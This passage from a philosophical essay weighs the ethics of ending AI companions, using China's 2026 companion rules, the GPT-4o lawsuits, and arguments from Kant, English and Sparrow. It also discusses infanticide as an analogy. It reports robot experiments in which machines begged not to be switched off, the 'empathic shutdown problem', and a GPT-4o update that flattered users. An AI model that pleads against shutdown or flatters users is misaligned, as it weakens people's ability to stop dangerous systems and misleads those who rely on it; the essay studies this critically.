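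### The Chinese shutdowns

The Chinese government has treated attachment as a reason to restrict AI companions. On April 10, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued rules for services that imitate a person and maintain an emotional relationship with the user (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026, in Japanese translation). Providers must not aim to replace social contact, or cater to users so excessively that they induce dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They must remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use, and they may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. Regulators can order a service to stop and fine its provider up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if someone's life or health is harmed.

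The rules don't prohibit companions for adults, and they even encourage providers to develop services that keep older people company. But Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the rules leave providers to judge what counts as sustained emotional interaction, and the largest companies were cautious. Tencent's Yuanbao removed custom characters on June 30. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen did the same when the rules took effect on July 15, with less than two weeks' notice. All three companies kept their general-purpose assistants, and many smaller companion apps kept operating.

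*我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"), a report by 冷杉RECORD (2026), describes what this was like for users. Cheng Yu was discussing dinner with her companion when she got a message that the character no longer existed. Zhan Wei had just dealt with a death in her family and wanted to talk to her companion about it, but found that the companion had been gone for three days.

Doubao users who moved their characters to Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, had to select the chat records by hand. One user couldn't transfer any of her records because somebody else had created the character. Volunteers shared software for exporting whole conversations. The rules require companies to let users copy their chat records and to announce a closure in advance, or promptly if advance notice isn't possible. They don't set a minimum notice period or require companies to help users move.

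For some users, attachment was both a comfort and a problem. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a woman named Chen who modeled a Doubao character on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She became addicted and clung harder to the past. When the service ended, she was overwhelmed by grief, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy elsewhere. She said she would gladly pay to have the original back. The shutdown hadn't ended her dependence by the time she spoke to the reporters, which weakens the argument that it did her a favor.

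冷杉RECORD reports that users filed nearly 1,000 complaints on consumer platforms and some tried to sue. ABC News found others urging people to phone the authorities. Many complainants denied being emotionally dependent and said they were defending their "digital intellectual property". This was sensible, because under rules against dependence, a user who admits how much she loves her companion gives officials evidence for removing it. But as a result, officials can't tell from the complaints how many people are grieving.

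Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists four of the state's reasons for the rules: national security, the public interest, healthy development of the industry and protection of people's rights. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, emphasized emotional dependence. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese policy discussions often cited American cases in which young people died after becoming attached to chatbots, especially the case against Character.ai. One young woman told ABC News that she suspected the government of wanting women to have more children, though the rules don't mention birth rates.

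Preventing manipulation and dependence is a good reason to change how companies design companions, and to keep some companions away from children. Just Security reports that some Chinese parents were relieved when the characters disappeared. But preventing these harms is a much weaker reason to cut off adults who are already attached, at short notice. If those adults are dependent, they are the people a sudden ending is most likely to hurt. Doctors often reduce a drug gradually when a patient depends on it, even if they think she should never have started. Chen Yu, a doctoral student who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters.

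### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o partly because of its warmth, and bereaved families have sued OpenAI over the same quality. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who killed himself that April, alleged that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence and that the model had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. Seven more lawsuits over GPT-4o followed in November. According to the Carnegie Endowment, another suit alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself.

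Such cases are hard to win in the United States. Knox and colleagues explain that courts mostly rejected similar claims against makers of video games and social media, often because the companies blamed the person's existing problems or argued that nobody could have foreseen a suicide. American law also offers little compensation for purely emotional harm, so a user whose only injury was grief over a lost companion would face a further obstacle.

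If the allegations are true, they are a powerful reason to withdraw or change the model, because a risk of death to a few people can outweigh the sadness of a great many. Other users may still have been right about what GPT-4o gave them, since the same warmth may have comforted one person and endangered another. How the company withdraws the model also matters, because users who are already suicidal may be among those who rely on it most. Sometimes a company can remove the dangerous behavior and keep the rest. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had led GPT-4o to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, but kept the model in service.

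### The incentive problem

If regulators never closed a service that enough people loved, every company would have a reason to make its users as attached as possible, and the companies that manipulated people most successfully would be the safest from closure. The rule would also make it harder to stop a system that ought to be stopped. Knox and colleagues describe one version of this, the "empathic shutdown problem", in which people may refuse to switch off a companion even when they believe it is dangerous.

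In one experiment, a small robot expressed fear and asked some participants not to turn it off. People left it on more often when it objected, and many said they had felt sorry for it. The participants had no history with the robot, so a user who has spent her evenings with a companion for two years might find it far harder to switch off.

Companies could create this kind of protection without planning to. AI developers often train models on the answers people prefer in single conversations, which is when Kirk and colleagues found relationship-seeking AI most appealing. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Moderately warm models produced the most attachment in their experiment, and the typical 2025 model was already close to that level of warmth.

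One response would be to announce that attachment will never count. Companies would then gain no protection by producing it, but the policy would harm users, who didn't design the product. It would be like discouraging reckless banking by letting customers lose their savings. Many governments insure deposits instead, so that they can close a bank without ruining the people who trusted it.

Something similar could work for companions. A regulator could require each company to set aside money, as its users become attached, for a long notice period, counseling and help with moving memories and characters. Attachment would then cost the company money instead of protecting it from closure. Knox and colleagues suggest going further, with insurance that keeps the servers running or contracts that require a failing company to publish its code. These measures would suit a harmless service that had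 run out of money, but they would be a mistake for a dangerous one that was closed to stop people from using it.

The company would have to pay while the service was growing. If it owed the money only when the service closed, it could save money by keeping a harmful companion running, and a bankrupt company might be unable to pay. Even with the money set aside, regulators would have to estimate how attached users were, and companies would have an incentive to understate that attachment. Outside researchers can survey the users, so this incentive is easier to correct for than an incentive to make people more attached.

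## Testing for harm to the character of those who end it

Suppose the user in the companion case has lost interest, nobody else wants the character, and the company has kept every promise it made. An employee could then delete the character without taking anything from anyone. But if he first made it beg for its existence while his colleagues laughed, many people would think badly of him. They might fear that he was teaching himself to be cruel, or think he was showing that he already was. Either would be a character reason against what he did, whether or not anyone grieved.

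### Kant on shooting an old dog

Both thoughts appear in Kant, who held that people have duties only to beings that can reason. His *Lectures on Ethics*, which Bhagratee (2024) quotes in *Question 1 (Kant)*, describe a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. Kant thought the man had not failed in any duty to the dog, but had damaged the humane feelings he ought to keep alive for the sake of other people. He warned that a man who is cruel to animals becomes hard toward human beings too, and added that "we can judge the heart of a man by his treatment of animals".

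The warning is a causal claim that cruelty makes people worse, and testing it would require following the man to see how he treats people afterward. The remark about the heart is expressive. It takes cruelty as a sign of a fault the man already has, so knowing what he thought and felt when he fired is enough to judge it. Either claim can be true without the other. A soldier who hates shooting stray dogs may still grow callous from doing it under orders, while a man who shoots his dog out of spite may go on treating everyone else as he did before.

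In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), excerpted on the course site Higher Philosophy, Kant allowed people to kill animals quickly and painlessly and to work them within their strength, but he abhorred agonizing experiments that served only curiosity. He also thought people should feel grateful to an old horse or dog for its long service, as if it had been a member of the household, though he considered this strictly a duty to oneself.

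The trouble with shooting the old dog seems to be the man's reason. The dog worked for him for years, and he gets rid of it once it stops being useful. The companion case looks uncomfortably similar, since the company used the character to attract customers and now wants to drop it because it loses money. But the man could probably have afforded to feed one dog, while a company can't run a large service at a loss forever. If the company owes thanks to anyone, it is more plausibly to the users who paid and confided than to the character.

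*Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004), a doctoral dissertation, raises two objections to Kant's argument. The first is that the argument depends on a psychological claim that may be false. The second is that it encourages people to act on an analogy between humans and animals that Kant himself thought mistaken, when he could more consistently have told them to stop drawing it. The second objection is unconvincing for real dogs, because they suffer, but much stronger for a machine with nothing at stake. If people can learn that a companion machine's plea is not like a person's, ignoring it need not dull their response to people.

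### English on keeping moral feelings coherent

The philosopher Jane English gave a reason to doubt that people can separate their feelings so neatly. In *Abortion and the Concept of a Person* (1975), she argued that even if a fetus isn't a person, it doesn't follow that anyone may do whatever they like to it, since animals aren't persons either and it is wrong to torture them for no reason.

English reasoned that moral rules work only if people have the sympathies and attitudes to support them. Those feelings respond to how a being looks and behaves, whether or not it meets a philosopher's definition of a person. According to lecture notes from the University of Western Ontario, she argued next that letting people treat some non-persons in ways we don't want people to be treated undermines the feelings that protect people. She therefore thought that any workable ethical theory must forbid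 some treatment of beings that closely resemble persons. She concluded, according to study notes by Peped (2012), that early abortion is hardly comparable to murder, but that abortion in the latest stages is "psychologically akin" to it.

This argument would protect the newborn girl even if the adoptive couple withdrew. She looks and cries like the other babies on the ward, and a nurse who killed her would still have to care for them. But the argument protects her only if killing her would affect how the nurse treats them. English accepted this in a footnote, writing that "it all depends on the facts of psychology" and that our moral customs are mistaken if people who do such things can still be trusted to treat people well.

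People do seem able to keep their feelings about one kind of being separate from their feelings about a similar kind. The RSPCA's *Do we love robots more than animals?* points out that some communities eat cows but balk at eating horses. The two animals are similar enough that resemblance alone can't explain the difference, so custom must explain part of it. Perhaps custom could also teach people to treat talking machines differently from talking people.

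A companion has no face, but unlike almost all other non-persons, it converses. How much this matters depends on who ends it. A user who torments her companion reads its replies as she does it. An engineer who shuts down a service with a million characters may type a few commands and never speak to any of them. English's argument gives some reason to worry about the user's character, but very little to worry about the engineer's.

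### From animals to robots

Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab brought this kind of argument to machines. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) asked whether the law might give robotic companions limited protection, like that given to animals by animal abuse laws. As John Danaher explains in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), she was concerned that cruelty to robots might encourage cruelty in general. She didn't think people could harm the robots themselves. Flattery notes in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* that several other ethicists of technology have drawn on Kant in the same way.

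In *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018) reject the comparison. Danaher sets out two of their replies. One is that the link between violence to animals and violence to people may be weak, since many farmers and slaughterhouse workers kill animals for a living without becoming violent towards people.

Farmers usually kill for a purpose and without wanting the animal to suffer, so their example is weak evidence about people who enjoy cruelty. It is more relevant to ending an AI system, because if killing animals every day needn't make someone callous toward people, switching off programs that feel nothing is even less likely to.

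They also reply that even if cruelty to humanlike robots did make people crueler, the law wouldn't have to protect the robots. It could restrict their design instead, so that they looked less human or showed no signs of suffering. Nobody can do this with animals, which suffer whatever they look like.

Redesign is a good option for companions that companies haven't built yet. It is harder for one that somebody already knows, because an update that removed its humanlike manner would itself end the character. But a company could make a smaller change and stop the character from pleading when someone closes it. Users would then not have to practice ignoring a cry for help, and most would lose nothing they valued.

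Danaher agrees with Johnson and Verdicchio that the comparison with animals adds little. Treating robots a certain way may affect people differently from treating animals that way, so researchers need evidence about robots. He expects this evidence to be hard to get, given the long dispute over violent films and video games.

### What cruelty to a machine shows about a person

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, wanted an objection to cruelty that didn't depend on settling that dispute. *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (Sparrow, 2020) begins with a video that Boston Dynamics released in 2015 to show how well its doglike robot kept its balance. A man kicks the robot hard in the side, and it staggers and recovers. Many viewers commented that they felt sorry for it or that the kick was cruel.

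Not everyone shares that reaction, so Sparrow offers clearer cases. In one, a man owns a white robot butler and a black one. He speaks politely to the white robot, but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Most people would call this racist without knowing whether he goes on to mistreat any black people. Sparrow explains the judgment through virtue ethics, which starts from character and asks what kind of person would do such a thing. Someone who enjoys "torturing" a robot has a cruel person's thoughts and feelings, even though the robot feels nothing. In Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023), he also stresses that most people can tell fantasy from reality, which is a reason not to rely on predictions about their later behavior.

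Other defenders of robots combine the two versions of the argument. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Anco Peeters and William McDonald argue in *Sympathy for Dolores* that people who mistreat social robots cultivate vices and so damage their own characters. This is a causal claim, so it needs evidence that Sparrow's argument doesn't need.

Sparrow doesn't think that kindness to a robot is a virtue. He isn't inclined to admire someone who pats a robot dog every day and gives it treats. He defends this asymmetry between cruelty and kindness by pointing out that attempted murder is nearly as bad as murder, even when the attempt was hopeless, while a hopeless attempt to help earns much less credit than real help. He adds that virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes knowing how the world works, and a wise person would know that the robot can't benefit. He makes an exception for someone who reasonably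 mistakes the robot for a real animal.

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, disputes the asymmetry. He argues partly that vice also takes practical wisdom, since anyone who wants to harm a robot has to know its weak points. But knowing weak points sounds more like skill than wisdom, since a torturer may know exactly what hurts and still lack the understanding of a good life that Sparrow counts as part of wisdom.

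Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether ordinary people share Sparrow's intuition. In their study, 146 American adults read short stories in which someone treated a robot anywhere from very badly to very well, and rated the person's virtue and whether the act was permissible. Participants praised kindness about as much as they condemned cruelty.

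This is only weak evidence against Sparrow's impression that his intuition is widely shared. Answers to the three questions about permissibility were barely consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.29, where researchers usually want at least 0.7). Wang and colleagues also inferred symmetry from the type of curve that best fitted the ratings, but a curve of that type can be steeper on one side of neutral than on the other. In any case, Sparrow was mainly arguing about how people *should* judge, which a survey can't settle.

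If he is right, a manager who torments a companion before deleting it deserves blame, but a manager who keeps one running to be kind to it deserves no praise. She may deserve praise if she does so to be kind to the user.

### Experiments on switching off and striking robots

Researchers have watched people end or hurt machines for about twenty years. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), participants spent eight minutes solving a puzzle with iCat, a small catlike robot with a moving face. The robot gave either clever or stupid suggestions, and was either agreeable or pushy. They knew that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them to switch it off, the robot begged them not to, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial. All 38 people in the analysis switched it off, but those with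 the clever, agreeable robot took almost three times as long as those with the stupid, pushy one.

Bartneck later told Popular Science, in *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*, that people hesitate especially when a robot would lose its memory or personality. That is plausible, but this experiment couldn't show it, because every participant expected the robot to lose both. The groups were also small, with eight people in the one that hesitated longest.

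In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. When the robot objected, saying it was afraid of being turned off, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with 1 of 42 when it stayed silent.

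Besides sympathy, the reasons people gave for leaving the robot on included curiosity about what it would do next and fear of pressing the wrong thing. The robot's earlier friendliness made no clear difference to whether people left it on, though people who liked it more reported slightly more stress afterward.

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people to hit a robotic toy bug with a mallet. Some had first read a story about the bug. In one version it was called Frank, was friendly, and liked the color red. The stories made people hesitate longer, most clearly when the bug lay still. People who scored higher on a standard test of empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others, also hesitated longer.

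| Experiment | Comparison | Average hesitation |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Clever and agreeable robot, or stupid and pushy robot | 34.5 or 11.8 seconds |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Robot that objected, or silent robot (only people who switched it off) | 10.0 or 4.7 seconds |
| Darling and colleagues | Motionless bug with a story, or without one | 6.5 or 2.6 seconds |
| Darling and colleagues | People with high empathic concern, or low | 6.4 or 3.6 seconds |

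The last result gives the expressive version some support, since people's behavior toward a toy reflected something about how they feel toward others. But the average difference was less than three seconds, which is too small to tell from one person's hesitation whether she was kind.

None of these three experiments measured how participants treated people afterward, so they can't test the causal version. They show that many people feel some reluctance, but not that overcoming it changes them. Other results suggest that people distinguish sharply between machines and human beings. Horstmann and colleagues describe a repetition of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a learner. When the learner was a robot, participants felt uncomfortable, but all of them went up to the maximum voltage, compared with 40% in the corresponding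 version with a human learner.

### Experiments with speakers and chatbots

Companion AI usually has no body, so aggression toward it is usually verbal. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) reports that 61% of people perceived mistreatment when aggression toward a robot, a smart speaker or a tablet was only verbal, and 85% did when it was also physical.

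*How Human is AI?* (2026) comes closer to testing Kant's warning, because it measured how people treated someone else after talking to a language model. Some participants blamed ChatGPT for performing badly while they worked with it, and others encouraged it to feel proud. They then wrote an email, without AI help, to an imagined subordinate who had admitted skipping a required test before a product launch. Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion than those from people who had praised it (2.21 against 1.38 on average), and the length of the emails didn't explain the difference.

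This suggests that harshness toward a chatbot can carry over to people, at least briefly. But the study compared blame with praise, so we can't tell whether blaming made people harsher or praising made them gentler. The participants also wrote their emails soon after using ChatGPT, when they might have been in a bad mood without any lasting change in character. The study didn't test whether ending a chatbot has a similar effect.

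A proper test of ending would need people who had used a companion for some weeks and were willing to give it up. Researchers could randomly assign some to close it with an ordinary goodbye, some to mock it first, and some to keep it until the study was over. A week or a month later, they could compare how patiently each group dealt with a stranger who made a mistake. If only the mocking group was less patient than the group that kept their companions, the harm would come from the mockery. If both groups that ended their companions were less patient, ending itself might be the cause, though grief can also make people impatient.

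### From cruelty to ending

When a theater closes a long-running play because it no longer sells enough tickets, the audience loses a character it loved, but nobody thinks the manager is cruel to the character. A company can likewise end a companion without cruelty. It can explain why, give notice, and let the people who built or talked to the character say goodbye.

Now suppose a second company closes an identical service on the same day, and a few employees spend the last hour making the characters beg and trading jokes about their answers. No user finds out. The outcome is the same at both companies, but the employees at the second have enjoyed what looked to them like suffering. The expressive version of Kant's argument explains why that is wrong, but gives no reason to keep the service open. On this view, the company should forbid the mockery, which would be almost no burden, but may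 still shut the service down.

Ending a companion can be callous even if everyone involved behaves politely. A manager who closes the service without a thought for the woman who confides in it nearly every evening is callous toward her, rather than toward the companion. If the company has already counted her loss as a reason against closing, it shouldn't count the loss again as a matter of character. The manager's callousness is a separate objection only if he ignored her, and he could answer it by taking her loss seriously and still deciding to close.

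What an act shows about a person's character also depends on what the person believed. If an engineer deletes the companion for fun, wrongly convinced that it wants to go on existing and will be terrified, his mistake doesn't excuse him, just as someone who pulls the trigger of a gun he thinks is loaded isn't excused because it was empty. A colleague who runs the same command believing that the companion has nothing to lose shows no cruelty.

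For the newborn girl, it is harder to separate how she is killed from the fact that she is killed. However gentle the method, anyone who kills her has to overcome the feelings that normally make adults protect a baby. If English is right about psychology, that could damage the killer's character even if the killer is sorry. But character reasons can't explain the common conviction that killing her would be wrong in every case. In McMahan's example, doctors would kill an orphaned newborn so that her organs could save three other children. They might do it with great regret, out of concern for the three. Their motives would be far better than those of parents who found a baby inconvenient, yet most people would still condemn the killing.

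### Whether sparing a machine misdirects sympathy

People can also go wrong by caring too much about machines. In an earlier paper, *The march of the robot dogs*, Sparrow argued that getting real satisfaction from a robot pet requires a deplorable kind of sentimentality. He thought people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and that indulging in such feelings violates it. If that's right, someone who refuses to switch off a companion because she can't bear to hurt it may be failing in a small way.

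An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute goes further and argues that empathizing with social robots will make people less empathetic toward one another. Its argument is that empathy takes long, unhurried attention, which people already give each other less and less. Like Kant's, this is a causal claim and needs the same kind of evidence. Darling and colleagues' results give a little reason to doubt it, because people who tended to feel more compassion for others hesitated more to hit the toy. But robots could still compete with people for time, since even a sympathetic person may give a robot companion evenings she might have spent with a lonely neighbor.

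Feeling something at the end needn't involve any mistake. People talk to the dead at gravesides without believing that the dead can hear them. A user who knows that her companion has no stake in continuing can still thank it and say goodbye, and she is no more mistaken than someone who closes the app without a word. She would be mistaken to keep paying for the companion *for its own sake*, since by assumption that does it no good. A company would make the same mistake at greater expense if it kept servers running out of pity for its characters and then had no money left to help grieving users.

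Misplaced sympathy is most dangerous when someone has a good reason to stop a system quickly, as in the empathic shutdown problem. An organization would make that problem worse if it treated reluctance to switch off a machine as a sign of good character. Telling staff to ignore every plea isn't ideal either, if English is right that such feelings help to protect human beings. It would be better to decide in advance who may order a shutdown and for what reasons, and to build systems that don't plead against being shut down.

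## Testing for harm to social trust and shared rules

Parents who leave a newborn in a hospital nursery overnight rely on a rule that nobody there may kill her, whatever the staff believe about her moral status. If the hospital allowed exceptions, the parents would have reason to fear for her even if every nurse was as kind as before. A society may therefore have a reason to protect all infants by rule, including any who have no right to life of their own. People also rely on AI companies, so similar reasoning might apply when a company ends an AI companion.

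### The line at birth

English common law holds that a legal person comes into existence at live birth. Warren (1989) defended that line in *The Moral Significance of Birth*. She thought that a newborn differs very little from a fetus just before birth, but argued that people should treat the newborn *as if* it had a much stronger right to life, because it has entered a social world in which others can know it and care for it. She said that we would have difficulty doing without this practice, which some philosophers would call a legal fiction.

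One of Warren's reasons was the danger of abuse. If human beings had to demonstrate thought or self-awareness to gain legal protection, powerful groups could declare other people mentally inferior, as they have often done to justify oppression by sex, race and class. She suggested that the capacity for sentience, or for regaining it, may be the only workable criterion for human beings who have been born. It protects the newborn girl, a man under anesthesia and a woman with advanced dementia, and it leaves officials very little to decide.

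Late fetuses can probably feel too, so the same criterion seems to protect them. Warren drew the line at birth because of what protecting fetuses would do to pregnant women. She describes the case of Angie Carder, who was dying of cancer in 1987 when her hospital obtained a court order for a Caesarean section. Carder, her family and her doctors all opposed it, and she and the baby died soon afterward. After birth, other people can protect a child without doing anything to the mother's body. On this argument, where the line belongs depends partly on who bears the burden of protection.

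Public Discourse (2010) criticizes the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman's view, on which a law against infanticide could rest only on adults' feelings and dispositions. The article contrasts this view with American law, citing the Born Alive Infants Protection Act, which both houses of Congress passed unanimously in 2002. The criticism is fair if the question is whether killing the girl wrongs *her*. But adults' feelings include parents' well-founded fear for their children, which is a serious reason for a law.

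Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought that infanticide could not frighten even the most timid person. The philosopher Peter Singer developed this point, arguing that anyone old enough to understand that her society permits killing newborns is too old to be killed under that policy, whereas a policy of killing adults would terrify adults.

Bentham's point leaves out people who fear for someone else. If hospitals were allowed to kill orphaned newborns for their organs, as in McMahan's example, every woman going into labor would have reason to fear that doctors might kill her baby if she died, even though the policy could never apply to her.

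However, a rule that rests on trust seems to allow exceptions that nobody discovers. If a doctor could kill one orphan in complete secrecy, no mother would become more afraid. He would still have a good reason to obey the rule. He may be wrong about the secrecy or about whether the killing is justified, and society took the decision away from doctors because they make such mistakes. But most people would condemn the killing even if he had made no mistake, and the rule can't explain why.

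### Engelhardt's social sense of "person"

The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt also based infants' protection on a status that other people give them. Queensborough Community College's *Severely Impaired Newborns and Infanticide* outlines his argument from a 1975 essay. He argued that persons are morally responsible for what they do, and no child is, so no child is a person in the strict sense. In his view, children are persons only in a social sense, as members of a family, and adults make decisions in trust for them. Engelhardt concluded that parents should decide whether doctors treat a severely impaired newborn, and that they could refuse if the treatment was very costly or the child had little chance of a full human life.

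He let society overrule the parents in two situations. It may intervene to spare a child unnecessary pain, which is a direct reason, or when neglect is so unreasonable that it would undermine respect and care for children, which is a social-practice reason. The second reason would protect the newborn girl, since she is healthy and her parents could hand her over to the other couple with little burden to themselves.

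A child's place in a family is an odd basis for her protection, though, when her family is what threatens her. The girl's protection comes instead from society's interest in how people treat children generally. If a society lost that interest, Engelhardt would have few other grounds for protecting her. In his later work, he warned that anyone looking for a general secular argument that infants have the rights of persons would get little satisfaction.

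### Moving the line to a month

If the line is a social choice, a society could draw it elsewhere. Skeptic Ink's *Freethought #Fridayreads* (2014) quotes a passage from *Practical Ethics* in which Singer suggested that a full legal right to life might, in at least some circumstances, begin a short time after birth, "perhaps a month". He thought this left an ample safety margin, because the law would still protect children well before they had any idea of their own future. He also saw a case for acting as if the right began at birth.

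Singer had in mind severely disabled infants, the subject of *Should the baby live?* (1985), which he wrote with Helga Kuhse. He wanted strict conditions on infanticide, but thought they might have more to do with its effects on other people than with any wrong to the infant.

A legal line a month after birth would be as exact as one at birth. But if the law allowed killing only in some circumstances during that month, somebody would have to decide which disabilities were severe enough, and could decide wrongly or out of prejudice. A line at birth avoids that decision, though a later one would give doctors the days or weeks they may need to find out how ill a baby is.

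Warren had another objection to waiting. A baby may be little more self-aware at two weeks than at birth, but by then more people love it, so she thought it would be cruel to leave the question open for weeks. The delay might also harm the babies who survive it. According to *From action to ethics*, infants become persons when others treat them as persons, by addressing them, responding to them and caring for them. Parents who held back for a month, in case they decided to end the child's life, might deprive her of some of this attention.

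### Whether permitted killing spreads

Many people oppose any exception to the rule against killing newborns because they expect the exception to widen. This erosion claim has a logical version and a causal version. The logical version is that anyone who accepts the reasons for infanticide must also accept worse things, as Rodger and colleagues argue about experiments on infants. The causal version is a prediction that people who get used to one kind of killing will come to tolerate others, whether or not their original reasons justify them.

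History provides some evidence about the causal version. In the passage that Skeptic Ink quotes, Singer lists societies that practiced infanticide, from Tahiti to Greenland and from nomadic Aboriginal Australians to the cities of ancient Greece. He calls absolute protection of infants "a distinctively Christian attitude rather than a universal ethical value". Elsewhere, he argued that the Greeks, who regularly killed or abandoned infants, seem to have been at least as reluctant to kill their fellow citizens as medieval Christians were.

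Warren cites the anthropologist Margaret Mead's 1935 account of childbirth among the Arapesh of Papua New Guinea. The father waited within earshot until the midwives called out the baby's sex, then answered "Wash it" or "Do not wash it". If the family already had several girls, he might leave another girl to die. Yet Mead portrayed the Arapesh as gentle people who treated their children with great affection. Warren concludes that it is unclear whether tolerating infanticide affects other moral norms, and she chooses not to base her argument on any such effect.

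These examples are strong evidence against the claim that infanticide *inevitably* makes people careless about other lives. They can't show that it has no effect, because nobody observed the same societies without infanticide. The Greeks also kept slaves, so their restraint toward fellow citizens is poor evidence that they respected human life in general.

Warren also reports that girls were the most frequent victims in almost every society that tolerated infanticide, and she thinks the practice probably reinforced male domination. She adds that courts in Christian Europe often executed single women whose infants had died, while married women whose infants died in equally suspicious circumstances usually escaped punishment. Killing did not spread from infants to adults in either case, but both suggest that when people have discretion over infants' lives, prejudice influences which infants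 die and which parents are punished. This is better evidence for the fear of abuse than for the erosion claim.

Most of these societies also drew a clear line of their own. Warren reports that families usually decided within a few days of birth and marked the infant's acceptance by washing, feeding or naming it. After that, they would not consider killing it except perhaps in unusual circumstances. Their history is therefore evidence about a brief, narrow permission, and much weaker evidence about what would happen if people could kill any human being who failed a test of self-awareness.

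Critics of infanticide often point to more recent cases. The Groningen Protocol is a set of Dutch guidelines that let doctors end the lives of some newborns who are suffering unbearably. In Catholic Moral Theology's *Helping Sick Children to Die*, a critic recalls asking Sauer, a defender of the protocol, why it didn't cover older children, and being told in effect that they were working on it. Cohen-Almagor writes in *Should the Euthanasia Act in Belgium Include Minors?* that Belgium, which had allowed euthanasia for adults since 2002, became the first country to legislate it for children in 2014. The Netherlands later adopted rules for incurably ill children between one and twelve.

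Permission did widen in both countries. But Belgium extended it from adults who ask to die to children who ask, which has little to do with killing newborns. The Dutch change is closer to what the critics feared. Still, the child's suffering is a direct reason in favor of death, and it is as strong for a five-year-old as for a newborn. Someone who accepted the rule for newborns could therefore accept the rule for older children without caring any less about life. A growing willingness to kill healthy children whom nobody wanted would be better evidence that concern for life was eroding.

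### Education instead of prohibition

In 1973, Warren considered the argument by opponents of late abortion that legalizing it would erode respect for human life. She doubted this, but thought that if the threat was real, teaching people to make the relevant moral distinctions would be a better response than restricting abortion. She added that the restrictions might damage respect for human rights just as much, because they disregarded the rights of women.

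Her reply is less convincing if someone uses it to defend infanticide, which she did not do. Forbidding infanticide burdens parents far less than forbidding abortion burdens pregnant women, as long as others will take the child, so a society has little reason to risk relying on education instead of a ban. It is also unclear what age limit teachers would teach, since Tooley first proposed one week and later argued that infants probably become self-aware at about three months.

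Education is a much better answer for companion AI than for infants. If people worry that shutting down talking programs will make us care less about each other, explaining how such a program differs from a human being is easier than explaining when an infant becomes self-aware. Education would also cost far less than forcing companies to keep every companion running.

The erosion claim is also weaker for companion characters because they don't grow into human beings. A newborn grows into a toddler gradually, so someone who permits killing at one age may find it hard to say where to stop. However, present AI systems may gradually develop into ones that do have interests, so careless habits are more likely to endanger those later systems than people.

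### Trust in a company that invited reliance

In the companion case, the company owes the user a considerate ending because it invited her to confide in its character. The social-practice reason concerns everyone else. If the company promises that her companion will always be there and then switches it off overnight, people who never used the service learn not to believe such promises. Some may avoid other services that would have helped them and lasted as promised.

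Losing trust isn't always bad. If no company can keep a companion running forever, people are better informed once they stop believing that one can. Lost trust does harm when one company's conduct makes people distrust others that deserve their trust, or when an honest company can no longer persuade anyone to believe it. A closure is therefore most damaging when it breaks a specific promise. A company that guarantees a character for a year and ends it when the year is up, as agreed, may even make such guarantees more believable.

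Researchers could measure this harm by asking people who have never used a companion how much they trust such services before and after a well-known closure. They could also compare closures that broke a promise with closures that didn't.

### Confidence in how companies decide

A company can give people good reason to distrust its decisions even if it breaks no promise. The rule against killing from birth onward works partly because it takes the decision away from people who would gain from the infant's death. But a company that closes a companion usually makes the decision itself and saves money by doing so, and outsiders can't easily check its claim that the service was unaffordable or unsafe.

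If the company has complete discretion, it may also spare characters for bad reasons. It might keep those whose users spend the most or have large followings, and delete those whose users are poor or too embarrassed to complain. This would be unfair to users even if the characters had nothing at stake, much as the European courts were unfair to single women regardless of an infant's moral status.

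A clear rule could prevent much of this without forbidding closures. For example, a company could promise 90 days' notice before closing any companion, unless a named safety officer certifies in writing that the system is dangerous. It could apply the same terms to all users and publish them before anyone signs up, so that users and journalists could check whether it kept to the rule. Many #Keep4o protesters were demanding a choice, and some people may accept losing a companion more readily if they can see that the company followed a fair procedure.

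Such a rule would be much weaker than the line at birth, which protects infants and so forbids killing the girl, because it would only govern how the company ends the companion. The weaker rule is appropriate because the fear of killing someone with a right to life supports the line at birth, and by assumption the companion has no such right.

### The precedent for later systems

Even if present AI companions have no interest in continuing, later systems may have one, and people may not notice exactly when that changes. People could adopt a fiction like Warren's and treat every AI system as if it had such an interest. Companies would then already be used to protecting AI systems when one first needed protection.

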